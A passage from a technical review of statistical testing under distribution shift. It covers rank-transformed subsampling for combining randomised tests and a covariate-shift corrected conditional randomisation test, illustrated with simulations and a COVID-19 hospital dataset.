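with the same kind of change to X₂. Since X₂ is downstream of Y, changing it has no effect on Y, whose distribution is the same in both environments. The empty set of predictors therefore passes the test, and the accepted sets have no variable in common. ICP always returned the empty set here, even with real draws from the target distribution. To learn about the causes of Y, the analyst must know the conditional distribution of a variable that affects Y.

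### Combining many resamples

Guo and Shah (2024), in *Rank-transformed subsampling*, object to basing a test's conclusion on one random resample. Two analysts using the same data and method can reach opposite conclusions because they used different random seeds. A single resample also wastes most of the data.

They illustrate how much this can matter with a simple model. Suppose each run of a randomised test gives a normal statistic with variance 1, and two runs on the same data have a correlation of 0.25. If the effect is large enough for a single run to reject half the time at the 5% level, two runs will disagree on 42% of data sets. The average of many runs has a variance of 0.25, and a test based on it rejects 95% of the time. The gain is larger when the correlation is lower. In the bandit simulation with a uniform target policy, two resamples of 173 rounds from 30,000 would share only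 about one round on average, so combining resamples could add a lot of power.

The difficulty is finding the right rejection threshold for the average. The runs depend on one another in an unknown way, and their average need not be normal even if each statistic is. There are rules that work under any dependence, such as doubling the average p-value, but they can have less power than a single run. Guo and Shah estimate the threshold from the data instead:

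1. Run the randomised test many times on the full data and average the statistics.
2. Draw many smaller subsamples, without weights, and run the randomised test the same number of times on each. For n = 1,000, their default settings give 600 subsamples of 144 points.
3. Rank all the statistics from all the subsamples together. Replace each by the value at the same rank in the known null distribution of a single run, usually a standard normal.
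4. Average the new values within each subsample. Reject if the average from the full data exceeds the 95th percentile of these averages.

The third step is the rank transform. If the null hypothesis is false, the subsample statistics also tend to be too large, which would raise the threshold and reduce power. The transform removes this bias but keeps the dependence between runs. Guo and Shah proved that the level approaches 5% in large samples if the single-run statistic and the average both converge in distribution. They also simulated a different randomised test, which splits the data to test whether a vector of means is zero. Two applications of the combined procedure disagreed on less than 5% of data sets, compared with up to 30% for a single split.

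Thams et al. also apply the method to a Verma constraint, in a trial that randomises treatment more than once. The four-variable graph can describe such a trial, with X₁ as the first treatment, X₂ as an intermediate result, X₃ as a second treatment whose probabilities depend on that result, X₄ as the final outcome, and H as the patient's underlying health. The null hypothesis is that the first treatment has no direct effect on the final outcome. The trial's design fixes q(x₃ | x₂), so the weights are known exactly, and the remaining problem is the randomness of the resample.

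### Weighting all the data instead

In *Covariate Shift Corrected Conditional Randomization Test*, Xu, Hong and colleagues (2024) test whether X and Y are conditionally independent given Z in a target population, without resampling and using outcomes only from a source population. The two populations may differ in the distribution of X, Z and a surrogate V, an intermediate variable such as the length of a hospital stay.

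Xu and colleagues build on the conditional randomisation test, which requires the distribution of X given Z. For each data point, the test draws counterfeit values of X from this distribution and ranks the real value among them by a score, here the product of X and Y. Under the null hypothesis, every rank is equally likely. One version sorts the ranks into a few equal bins and uses a chi-squared test to check whether the bins contain similar numbers of points. Xu and colleagues replace the number of points in each bin with the sum of the points' weights and adjust the threshold. An enhanced version reduces the variance by subtracting a function of X, Z and V whose mean in the target population is known.

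In their simulations there were 500 source observations with outcomes, and 1,000 without outcomes from each population for estimating the weights. All three methods rejected slightly too often when the sample for estimating the weights was small, but otherwise kept their level. Their power in two of the settings was:

| Setting | Importance resampling | Weighted test | Enhanced weighted test |
|---|---|---|---|
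| X affects Y only through V | 33% | 44% | 80% |
| X also affects Y directly | 40% | 62% | 86% |

The enhanced test lost its advantage over the basic weighted test when the model for V was badly wrong.

This supports the objection that resampling discards useful data, but the weighted test also makes demanding assumptions. The analyst must know the joint distribution of X, Z and V in both populations, or have enough data without outcomes to estimate it. The distribution of Y given X, Z and V must be the same in both populations. The proof also requires the weights to have a finite fourth moment, whereas the resampling test needs only a finite second moment. In these simulations even the second moment is infinite, because the relationship between X and V changes so much between the populations. The comparison is therefore informative about performance under extreme weights, but neither method's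 guarantee applies.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether COVID-19 medication was related to death within 90 days, using hospital records from Duke University Health System. The source data were 1,131 admissions before 30 November 2021, and the target population was 792 later admissions. The two weighted tests gave p-values of 0.025 and 0.032, while importance resampling gave 0.663. Xu and colleagues regard this as further evidence that the weighted tests have greater power, since other studies have found that such medication reduces deaths. But a p-value from one random resample could have been quite different with another seed. The outcome distribution also probably changed between the two periods. Mortality fell from 14.3% to 3.7%, and Xu and colleagues suggest that vaccines, better treatments and new variants may have contributed. Their covariates include neither vaccination nor variant,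 so patients with the same recorded characteristics may well have had a different risk of death in the later period.
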